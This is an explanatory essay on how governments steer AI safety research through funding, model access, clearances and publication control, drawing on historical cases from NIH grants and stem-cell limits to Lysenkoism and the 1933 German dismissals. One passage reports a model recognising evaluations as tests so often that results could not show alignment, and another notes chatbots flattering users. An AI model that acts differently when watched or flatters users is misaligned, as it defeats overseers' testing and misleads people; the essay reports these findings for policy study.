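# Government direction of AI safety research: what is funded, permitted and published

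## What does it mean for a government to direct a research field?

Governments direct research when they deliberately influence what a field studies, who may work in it, or what its members publish. Most of this is routine. For example, a ministry might decide that batteries matter more than coal this decade and fund battery research, so chemists who want the money propose battery projects. In more extreme cases, the Soviet state outlawed genetics and the United States imposed legal secrecy on parts of nuclear physics. Calling a measure "direction" therefore doesn't imply that it is a good or bad idea.

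Governments now face choices about what AI safety research is funded, permitted and published. This research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, measure their dangerous abilities, and prevent serious harm from them.

### What AI safety researchers do

Part of the field, called alignment, tries to make a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. After its initial training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. Developers have it write two answers to the same question, ask people which they prefer, and repeat this many thousands of times. They train a separate scoring model to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Nearly every commercial chatbot has gone through some version of this process.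 A known flaw is that the model learns to flatter people, because they like to hear that they are right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists preventing and measuring this flattery as urgent work, because chatbots have reinforced vulnerable users' harmful beliefs.

Other researchers build evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. One example is an uplift study, which measures how much a model adds to the abilities of a would-be attacker. Researchers recruit people with no training in biology, split them at random into two groups, and give both a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as making a weapon. One group may use the internet, the other may use the internet and the model, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Such tests matter most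 for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, because nobody has yet established what they can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Another kind of study examines a model's internal workings, because a model may behave differently in a test than outside it. Bengio and colleagues recount an example in the Singapore document. When the evaluation firm Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output identified the situation as a test so often that the firm concluded its results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Researchers can record the numbers that pass between a model's layers during tests and during ordinary work, look for a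 pattern that distinguishes the two, suppress that pattern, and see whether the model then behaves worse. Developers have so far made little use of such techniques in their commercial products.

The boundaries of AI safety research are less clear than the examples suggest. The Singapore document excludes policy research and covers only technical work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". That distinction is hard to apply to training with human feedback, which made models both safer and easier to sell. A government that promises money for safety therefore still has to decide which research qualifies.

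Two public bodies make many of those decisions. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to be industry's main contact in government and to lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. AISI, its British counterpart, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI tests leading models before their release,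 does its own research and funds outside researchers through grants.

The name changes are a small example of the boundary moving. The British change came with a stronger focus on security risks, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the technology industry's trade association. NIST says that CAISI's national security tests will concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and its examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, not flattery. The AI Security Institute has narrowed its work less than its name might suggest, since it still counts alignment and the influence of AI on people's views among its research areas.

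### One study and the places where a state can act

A government can direct a research field in three ways. It can influence which topics are studied by funding some questions and not others. It can limit who does the research by deciding who may enter the country, hold a security clearance or handle a model. It can also decide what is published and when.

A university group might want to run an uplift study on a frontier model before its release. The group might also want to take an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, and retrain it for harm to see what a determined attacker would get.

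The state may influence a research group's work before the group writes anything, because official priority lists show researchers where funding is likely. Some people want more of these lists. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) asked the White House science office and the National Science Foundation to name AI security problems as national priorities, so that funding agencies, national laboratories and companies would work from a common list.

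Next, researchers need a funding call that covers their work. AISI's Alignment Project, for example, asks for research on alignment, according to *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* on the grants site Research Connect. A group that measures how much AI models help people build weapons would probably have to look elsewhere or describe its work differently. If it finds a call that fits, a review panel ranks its proposal. The state can influence this step by choosing the reviewers, adding a criterion, or letting an official overrule the ranking. Under arm's-length funding, ministers set the budget and experts choose the projects, which is meant to keep officials out of this step. A rejected applicant can hardly tell whether officials stayed out unless the rejection letter gives reasons.

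Once it has funding, the group needs access to the models. The access companies grant ranges from none, through a chat window or programming interface, to weights that anyone can download. Ordinary customers get the commercial product with its safeguards on, so a study of that product measures the safeguards as much as the model's underlying ability. Developers frequently give government testers at CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The university group may therefore need an official partner, and the government decides whom to accept. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal jobs, guest researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits as ways for outsiders to take part.

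Retraining the open-weight model also requires computing power. Britain has built public machines for this kind of work, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer, and AISI has priority access to them. Whoever manages the queue for such a machine influences research by deciding which projects run first, even if they never reject a proposal.

A government can also limit who can work on a study. The group's best student may come from abroad and need a visa. If the study involves controlled technology, showing her that technology can count as an export under US law (a "deemed export"), although research whose results are ordinarily published is largely exempt. CAISI's agreements with companies also allow testing in classified environments, which only people with a clearance may enter. Without one, she could not work on the sensitive half of the study if it moved there.

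A funder or official partner may have a right to review a paper before it is published. Pre-publication review is especially awkward for evaluations, because a cautious reviewer will want to cut the tasks on which the model helped most and the prompts that elicited that help. Other laboratories need those details to repeat the study. In the Singapore agenda, Bengio and colleagues ask that evaluation reports document the task, the test environment and the procedure for eliciting the ability, since results depend heavily on all three.

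Finally, a government can control what is released, and may withhold a report even after it is finished and approved. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, June 2026) says that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the abilities of leading models. A government can also use release to help a field. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and any group that adopts it also adopts some of the institute's testing practices.

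### From priority-setting to prohibition

Few scientists would call all of these steps interference. Singapore's exercise is about the mildest form of direction. The country hosted a meeting in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting list, which is not binding, though its writers hope it will inform research funding. A national agenda backed by grants has more influence but is still ordinary priority-setting. Conditional grants go further, because researchers get the money only if they avoid a topic, drop a foreign partner or submit their drafts. The strongest form of direction is a state ban on the work, which applies no matter who funds it.

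Proposals to ban AI work have so far focused more on building systems than on studying their safety. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Such a law would affect safety researchers if their experiments required the banned system, or if a prosecutor could not tell their work from an attempt to build one.

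To judge how much a measure constrains research, it is more useful to ask who decides, whether the reasons are public, and whether other funders remain than to look at the measure's legal form, which is a poor guide.

AISI provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, but the independent writing team has full discretion over the content. CAISI has recently moved closer to government. Two former officials told the Associated Press, for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), that the centre now had a direct connection to the White House and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office there. Critics fear that politicians will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, since an agency can gain funding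 while losing independence.

Public reasons matter because researchers can only argue with criteria they can read. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A voluntary framework would normally be at the mild end of the range, but this one's secrecy makes it less mild. Hiding some test questions is defensible, because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen and attackers can learn from it, but that hardly justifies withholding the starting date. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

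The effect of a ministry's refusal to fund a study depends on whether other funders exist. The refusal only expresses a preference if a charity will pay for the study, but if nobody else will, a condition on the ministry's grant works much like a ban. AISI's Alignment Project complicates this a little, because the Canadian AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and several charities also support it. Pooling brings in more money, but it could also mean that an applicant rejected once has been rejected by several funders.

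### Why AI safety is an unusual case

Controlling grants and university posts gives a government considerable control over most disciplines, but less over AI safety, where a few companies own the frontier models, decide how much of them outsiders may see, and employ many of the people who know how to study them. Kraprayoon writes that much of the critical expertise is in universities, start-ups and leading AI companies rather than in traditional government laboratories. AISI's own staff list supports this: its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

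Private donors were also there first. By 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker spending mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was paying for work on the risks of advanced AI, and in the same year the Future of Life Institute, a charity, gave out research grants from a donation by Elon Musk. Public agencies had supported neighbouring work on reliable software, but Britain set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, from which AISI grew, only in 2023. The private sums are still large. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI, according to Bengio and colleagues in the international report, beside which AISI's seed grants for the same purpose, of up to £200,000 each, look very small. (The pledge covers much besides safety, so the comparison flatters the foundation.)

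Private funding also leaves gaps. Kraprayoon argues for public funding because companies fix the failures that lose them customers but tend to neglect expensive basic research with no early commercial return, such as work on why models acquire abilities that nobody predicted. Public funding alone does not give researchers access to the models, so he also proposes a consortium in which companies would contribute access and computing credits and keep the commercial rights to the results.

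A government's refusal to fund an alignment study may matter little when companies and charities are paying for similar ones. Its access to companies' models matters more. By May 2026 CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations, some on models that the public had never seen, and no research grant would by itself have let a university do the same. But the agreements behind those tests are voluntary. Companies have also been promoting independent evaluators, whose access they can limit and whose findings they can disregard. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing.

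## How far does public money change what scientists study?

Governments most often direct research through grants, and ministers who announce a new programme usually assume that scientists will change topics to get the funding. Economists who tested this on medical research found that scientists do, but that even a small change of topic is expensive and tends not to last. Withdrawing money or attaching conditions to it can quickly have a large effect, mostly on researchers who have nowhere else to apply.

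### How a funder steers

Governments award much of their research money without setting a topic. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, scientists often propose their own ideas. A panel of other scientists scores the proposals, which then compete for the budget of the NIH institute that covers the disease. Under this system, an official who wants more work on a neglected subject depends on scientists to propose it.

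Officials who don't want to wait can publish a targeted call for applications. The NIH typically reserves $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and convenes a separate panel to judge the applications, which matters because ordinary reviewers can be hard on risky work. Some calls begin when NIH staff look for subjects on which they have no active grants. Others begin in Congress, whose members write requests for research on particular diseases into spending bills and follow up by phone. NIH staff often dilute these requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, for example, Congress asked for Zika research, and the NIH put a Zika vaccine into a call that also covered many other viruses and bacteria.

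A funder can also change the criteria reviewers use to judge every proposal. The US National Science Foundation, for example, asks reviewers to consider a project's "broader impacts" on society as well as its scientific merit. Changing the criteria costs the funder almost nothing, but applicants can often satisfy a new criterion by describing the same experiments differently.

A funder can attach conditions to a grant or end it early, as US agencies have often done since 2025. Ending a grant early does more damage than rejecting the application, because the laboratory has already hired people and bought equipment for that topic.

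### The price of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020), an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to change a scientist's research direction. He paired the NIH's targeted funding calls with roughly 140,000 scientists who could have answered them, which gave him about 20 million pairs. For each pair, he knew how much money the call offered and whether the scientist applied. To measure how far the scientist would have to move, he used an algorithm that compares the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers and rates them as similar if they share many terms that are rare elsewhere.

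Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. Scientists were more likely to apply when a call offered more money and when it was closer to their past work, and Myers compared the two effects to get an exchange rate between money and similarity. If V is what a scientist expects to gain by applying, p the money on offer and s the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work, the rate is (∂V/∂p) ÷ (∂V/∂s). This is how much similarity a scientist would give up for one more dollar. Generous calls also attract more competitors, which discourages scientists from applying, so Myers predicted how many rivals each scientist would expect and held that number constant.

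Similarity mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's summary of the results, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times larger than that of being at the 80th. To offset a drop in similarity of one standard deviation, the money a scientist could expect had to rise fourfold. That meant an extra $1 million a year, according to the working paper's abstract in *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

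A move of one standard deviation is small. In an appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would be a DNA vaccine against a relative of HIV, still in rhesus monkeys. Most outsiders would say that the team had not changed its subject. Myers (2019) estimates in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a larger move, changing direction by 30%. That is more than any of the NIH's common grants provide.

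Switching subjects is difficult partly because of equipment, since a single instrument can cost over $100,000. The other obstacles are harder to measure in money. Scientists spend years learning one specialism, judge new ideas by what they already know, and often like their subject. Myers knew of no grant meant to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Funders pay for the research itself and leave scientists to deal with the expense and difficulty of switching.

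He also checked whether the winners of targeted grants did what the funder wanted. Since winners may be better scientists than losers, he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

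The extra cost of targeted calls is not necessarily wasted. In the published paper, Myers finds that it may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these calls. In the working paper, Myers concluded more cautiously that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal.

His estimate may overstate how hard it is for scientists to change topics, because NIH staff often write calls for subjects that scientists have avoided, and some of the apparent difficulty could be dislike of the topic. Requests from Congress may bias the result the other way, since lobbying for a disease tends to be stronger where the science is promising. The data cover only people who already have a research record, so they can't show how students choose a first topic. A $3 million call is also weak evidence of what a government could do with a billion dollars over ten years,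 when universities would have time to create new posts and train people to fill them.

### Conditions on stem-cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, but a laboratory that worked on both kinds had to keep the two operations physically and organisationally separate. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured how research changed afterwards.

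Other countries were catching up in most sciences anyway, so simply counting American papers before and after 2001 would have been misleading. Furman and colleagues therefore compared stem-cell research with a similar field that the policy did not affect, RNA interference, which is a method of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, biologists thought them similarly important, and a laboratory could not easily switch from one to the other. They took 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, then counted how many later papers cited them each year from inside and outside the United States. If the American contribution fell in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the general rise of foreign science could not explain the difference. Economists call this design difference-in-differences.

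American stem-cell output was 35 to 40% below the expected level over the whole period. The shortfall was largest in 2002 and 2003, at about 59%, and averaged 29% between 2004 and 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Output fell by about a third at the 25 leading American universities and by 46% elsewhere, and only the leading universities recovered almost completely. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, which few universities could do. Scientists also got around the policy by working with colleagues abroad, and papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind only in 2001. State governments promised money too, but it mostly came too late to explain the upturn in 2004. New Jersey was the first state to award project grants, in December 2005.

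The restrictions were a burden even for well-placed scientists. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, a private research centre in California, told The Scientist (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*) that he was limiting his effort in the field because raising private money and equipping a second laboratory took time and resources from other work.

The 35 to 40% figure calls for caution for two reasons. The decline began in 2001, too early for an announcement in August to explain much of it. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election contributed, because the new administration had frozen all the applications the NIH had invited. The result also depends on the comparison group. Measured against research on adult and animal stem cells, American embryonic work fell significantly behind only in 2002 and 2003. The economists distrust this comparison because scientists could move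 from embryonic cells to the other kinds. But such moves should have made the gap look larger, so American stem-cell research in general may have been losing ground for some other reason.

The policy may not have been a cut, since no administration had funded work on these cells before. Scientists were disappointed mainly because the previous administration had promised more generous rules. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, argues that the policy increased the field's total funding by provoking states, companies and charities to step in. Furman and colleagues estimate that private money roughly matched federal money in those years, but if it was compensating for the policy, it came too slowly to prevent the early fall.

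### Gun research after 1996

The limits on American gun research were less clear than those in the stem-cell policy, and researchers had to guess what was allowed. In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, funded studies of gun injuries, including one that linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association, the main gun owners' lobby, campaigned against the CDC's injury centre. In 1996 Congress added a one-sentence provision, named after Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas, to the agency's budget. Under it, no injury-prevention money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control".

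The Dickey Amendment does not mention research, but Congress also took $2.6 million from the CDC's injury centre, the amount the centre had spent on gun studies the year before, and returned it for work on brain injuries. Officials took this as a signal to avoid funding gun research. Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a campaign group, calculated in 2013 that CDC spending on gun research had fallen by 96%.

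A 2017 study by David Stark and Nigam Shah in the medical journal JAMA supports the same conclusion. They compared research on the leading causes of death with the number of people each one killed. Between 2004 and 2015, gun violence research received 1.6% of the federal funding and produced 4.5% of the papers that the death toll would predict. The amendment can't explain the whole gap, however, because research on falls received an even smaller share of its predicted funding, and Congress had never discouraged it.

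Officials and researchers avoided far more than the law forbade. The CDC funded very little research on questions such as whether locked storage prevents accidents, though such a study does not promote gun control on any ordinary reading. Arthur Kellermann and Frederick Rivara, two doctors who had studied gun injuries, wrote in JAMA in 2013 that nobody knew exactly what the law allowed and that no federal employee would risk a career or the agency's budget to find out. In 2011, the New York Times reported that the CDC asked researchers it funded to warn it before publishing anything on firearms, and that it passed the warnings on to the National Rifle Association.

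Later events suggest that the main obstacle was a lack of money rather than the wording. President Obama told the CDC to resume gun research in 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, but Congress did not fund it and little changed. In 2018 Congress stated that the agency was free to study the causes of gun violence, but again provided no money. Congress restored funding only in the 2020 budget, which gave the CDC and the NIH $12.5 million each and left the 1996 sentence in force.

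Individual applicants also censor themselves. In 2003 members of Congress questioned a list of NIH grants, many of them for research on sex, HIV and drug use. The NIH defended the grants. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the scientists on the list and found that about half now removed controversial words from their applications and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Her survey had no comparison group, and the scientists who answered may have been the most upset. A scientist who removes a word may still do the same study, but one who drops a topic before applying leaves no rejected proposal on file, so outsiders can hardly tell that anything is missing.

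### AI's own record

AI researchers have had their own experience of losing government money, and histories of the field usually blame two reports and a law.

The earliest of these concerned machine translation. By the mid-1960s American agencies had spent about $20 million on it, largely in the hope of reading Soviet documents. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for an assessment, and its Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and that no useful system was in prospect. Government support nearly disappeared for over a decade, according to John Hutchins, a historian of the subject. But confidence had been falling before the report. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, once a leader of the field, had argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation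 was impossible, and the large project at Georgetown University lost its government funding in 1963. The agencies acted on the committee's criticism of machine translation more than on its recommendation to spend more on basic research on language and computers.

The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the US Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Senator Mike Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic science. The change threatened AI research because the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had funded the main laboratories generously and asked few questions. Congress softened the wording after a year, but ARPA's managers kept asking for military uses and reduced support for open-ended work during the 1970s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the amendment. The roboticist Hans Moravec, a student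 at the time, blamed his colleagues for promising ARPA more than they could deliver.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review artificial intelligence research. In his 1973 report, he accepted work on industrial automation and on modelling the brain, but saw little value in the general-purpose robotics that was supposed to connect them. He argued that methods which solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to check grew explosively. Funding fell, and Edinburgh, then the leading British centre, suffered most. The historian Jon Agar found in 2020 that the council had given Lighthill a steer before he wrote his supposedly independent report. Edinburgh's researchers had also been quarrelling among themselves. The report may therefore have justified a decision that officials were already inclined to make.

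Nobody has studied these episodes with a comparison group like the one in the stem-cell study. Funding clearly fell and researchers felt the loss, but it is unclear how much of the research would have stopped anyway once the promised machines were not delivered.

### What a $100 million safety programme would buy

Suppose a government offers $100 million in grants to draw established scientists from other fields into AI safety, and that the move is a 30% change of direction. By Myers's estimate, each scientist would need an expected award of about $4 million to apply. The expected award is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, and the expected awards of all applicants cannot total more than $100 million. The programme can therefore attract at most about 25 such applicants. If half of them win, 12 or 13 people receive about $8 million each and change direction, while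 the others presumably return to their previous work.

Few funders would give out grants that large. A more likely design is 100 grants of $1 million. If 200 people apply, the expected award per applicant is $500,000, an eighth of Myers's price for a 30% change. If the price rose in proportion to the size of the change, which is a simplification, that sum would pay for a change of about 4%. The programme would mostly attract people already close to the subject, such as a researcher who tests image-recognition systems for errors and is willing to test language models instead. It would attract few cryptographers or neuroscientists, and some of the people who joined would leave the subject after four or five years unless the government renewed their grants. By the same arithmetic, the £15 million (about $20 million) with which Britain opened its Alignment Project could draw five applicants who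 would each have to change their research by 30%.

These figures may be badly wrong for AI. Changing topic could cost much less than in biology, because a machine-learning researcher can often reuse the same code and computers and has no animals to rehouse. Many researchers already worry about the dangers of AI and might accept less money to work on them. But AI researchers could also be more expensive to attract, because technology companies may offer them several times a professor's salary, an option that biologists considering an NIH call did not usually have. The $4 million figure is also out of date, since many of the applications Myers analysed date from around 2004 and research costs have risen since. The similarity scores come from a system built for medical papers, so nobody has worked out what a 30% change would mean in AI.

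The example also leaves out people who have not yet specialised. A doctoral student choosing a first topic has no laboratory to refit and little expertise to abandon, so $100 million spent on scholarships and junior posts could bring in far more than 25 people. They would need several years of training first, and Myers's data do not show how many would stay.

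## What happened when states ruled on which theories were true?

Governments that fund research usually leave scientists to decide which theories are right. In the twentieth century, a few governments made that decision themselves. The Soviet Union banned genetics from 1948 until the mid-1960s, and China abolished sociology for 27 years. Nazi Germany dismissed scientists for their ancestry and politics, but it never adopted an official physics, although two Nobel laureates tried to establish one.

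### How the Soviet Union banned genetics

In the 1920s the Soviet government was proud of its geneticists. Their leader, Nikolai Vavilov, travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for plant breeding, and American geneticists came to work in Soviet laboratories. Then Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms, food ran short, and officials wanted quick results from scientists. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how these conditions helped Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family.

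Lysenko promoted vernalization, which means chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers can sow them in spring. The method was old, and nobody had found that it raised yields. Lysenko also believed that the treated plants passed the change on to their offspring, which geneticists already knew to be false. Several experts advised thorough testing, but in 1931 the authorities ordered farms to adopt the method at once. Geneticists promised new crop varieties in four to five years, while Lysenko promised them in two to three. By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took far too much labour and that the chilled seeds often failed to germinate. Lysenko blamed these failures on enemies, which appealed to Stalin.

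The Soviet state shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938. Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938. He and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister about Vavilov. The police then arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison. The terror killed many of Lysenko's opponents but did not make his theory compulsory. Soviet universities continued to teach genetics, and biologists continued to criticise him.

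By 1947, biologists at Moscow State University were openly attacking Lysenko's ideas about evolution, and he wrote to Stalin to ask for protection. He reported on the branching wheat he was growing from 200 grams of seed that Stalin had personally given him, and asked for administrative measures against the geneticists. Stalin replied four days later that only Lysenko's school of biology was scientific.

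The agricultural academy met from 31 July to 7 August 1948, with about 700 people present. Lysenko's speech, which Stalin had reviewed, took up the first day. Of the 56 people who spoke after him, eight defended genetics. Until the party newspaper Pravda printed Lysenko's speech on 4 August, some participants still thought the party would not decide a scientific question. In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. The geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him. He could not return to science for ten years.

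The minister for higher education then ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. The universities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors, in the autumn of 1948. Borinskaya and colleagues quote an estimate that several thousand people in all lost their jobs, rank or leadership posts. Officials destroyed several biology textbooks, and laboratories lost the mutant strains their experiments depended on. Prezent took over the biology faculty in Moscow, and Lysenko made himself head of genetics at the country's main agricultural college, so the next generation of students learned the subject from his supporters. The first new Soviet genetics textbook came out in 1963.

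The ban was less complete than it looked. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yield wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the 1948 meeting that his work was based on Lysenko's biology. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, other leading breeders also pretended to follow Lysenko. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist and president of the Academy of Sciences, endorsed Lysenko in public but wrote in his diary that it was all "so sad and shameful". In return for his endorsement, the party let him carry out the academy's purge himself, and its institutes lost fewer people than the universities.

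Lysenko's fall was slow and mostly political. Stalin allowed some criticism of him in 1952 but died the next year, and the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed Lysenko's promises of bigger harvests. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, among them heads of the nuclear and space programmes, demanded an end to his control of biology. He lost the presidency of the academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. Genetics returned to the curriculum only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. By then biologists had known the structure of DNA for 11 years. The official who had chaired the 1948 meeting ran the agricultural academy until 1978.

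### Cybernetics, physics and the bomb

Cybernetics is the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. The Soviet campaign against it began in May 1950, when a journalist mocked the American excitement about computers. No official had commissioned the article, and it did not mention cybernetics, but other editors took it as a signal. Libraries withdrew the field's founding book, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, and in 1954 a philosophical dictionary called the subject a "reactionary pseudoscience". The campaign produced only about ten publications, mostly by people who had not read Wiener. The head of the party's science department later said that Stalin had never opposed cybernetics and had tried to advance computing. Like the American officials who stopped funding gun research, Soviet editors and librarians apparently went further than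 anyone had told them to.

Cybernetics recovered much faster than genetics. A military computer scientist had read Wiener's book in the secret library of a weapons bureau, and in 1955 he and two colleagues defended cybernetics in a philosophy journal that had denounced it two years earlier. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a council to promote the subject, and in 1961 a party congress declared it a major tool for building communism. This official support helped geneticists, who could do their research under the council as "biological cybernetics". It also attracted people who were more interested in a career than in the subject, and by 1967 the council covered as many as 15 disciplines, including "legal cybernetics".

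Party philosophers had also accused relativity and quantum mechanics of "idealism", the error of putting mind before matter, and officials planned a meeting to condemn them. Borinskaya and colleagues write that only the military importance of nuclear research stopped the meeting. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway recounts a story that the head of the secret police asked the bomb project's scientific director whether the two theories were really idealist, and the director answered that there would be no bomb without them. The story is second-hand, but the timing fits. The meeting was due in March 1949, five months before the first Soviet nuclear test. In 1950 the state went ahead with similar meetings on physiology, cytology and microbiology.

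The bomb protected physicists at most in part. It explains why the state did not dismiss them or rewrite their equations, but attacks on "reactionary Einsteinianism" grew worse in 1952, when the country already had the weapon. Computing fared similarly, since the state built the machines while its newspapers ridiculed the theory. Usefulness alone does not explain why physics was treated better than genetics, which was also useful to a hungry country. The usefulness of genetics was harder for officials to see. They could tell whether a bomb worked, but a failed harvest could have many causes, and Lysenko could always blame other people for it.

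### The German dismissals of 1933

The Nazi government began by removing people from the universities. A law of April 1933 forced civil servants with a Jewish parent or grandparent to retire and allowed the government to dismiss any whose political loyalty it doubted. Most professors were civil servants, and further decrees extended the law to university teachers who were not. Although the law exempted most people who had been in their posts since 1914 or had fought at the front until 1935, German universities had lost 1,111 of their 7,266 researchers, about 15%, by the end of 1934.

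Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, studied how the dismissals affected doctoral students in mathematics. The universities dismissed 41 of 224 mathematics professors. Those 41 had produced almost half of the field's recent work in leading journals, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors, and when the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics was doing there, Hilbert replied that there was really none left. Berlin University lost five of its 13, while many other departments lost nobody.

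Waldinger, an economist, studied how much students benefit from good professors. This is normally hard to measure because the best students choose the best departments and might have done well anywhere. The dismissals, however, lowered the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to their students. He compared students in those departments with students elsewhere, before and after 1933, much as Furman and colleagues compared stem-cell research with a similar field. His data cover 690 people who completed doctorates between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers had cited its professors' earlier papers.

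When a department's quality fell by one standard deviation, a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal fell by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%. The chance of ever becoming a full professor fell by 10 points, from an average of 19%. Many chairs stayed empty for years because the German states did not want to pay both a pension to a dismissed professor and a salary to a successor.

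Waldinger's later *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings. A 10% loss of scientific talent reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. His *Peer Effects in Science* found that losing good colleagues from their department did not make the remaining professors less productive, though losing good co-authors did. The students, who had few contacts outside their own university, suffered more than the professors from the departures.

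These estimates come from an unusually abrupt purge, and modern science depends much more on expensive equipment, according to an LSE summary of the bombing study. The estimates also measure the loss to Germany rather than to the world. Most of the dismissed mathematicians went abroad, the largest group to the United States, and British and American scholars set up organisations in 1933 to find them posts.

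### The failure of "German physics"

Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, also wanted the Nazi state to rule on theories. In *German Physics* (1936), Lenard claimed that Germans could observe nature without preconceptions and that Jews could not. As Scientific American's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"* points out, the campaign against Einstein's physics came from these two scientists, not from ignorant party officials. Lysenko, too, had asked the state to settle his argument with other scientists.

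At first Stark looked likely to succeed. The regime put him in charge of the country's main research funder and its physical standards institute, and he also wanted control of university appointments, the journals and the German Physical Society. Hoffmann and Walker (2004), in *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism*, recount that he presented his plans in September 1933, just after the physicist Max von Laue had given a talk likening the campaign against Einstein to the persecution of Galileo. The society chose an industrial physicist as its president instead of Stark. He also quarrelled with powerful Nazis, and he lost control of the research funder by 1936 and the standards institute by 1939.

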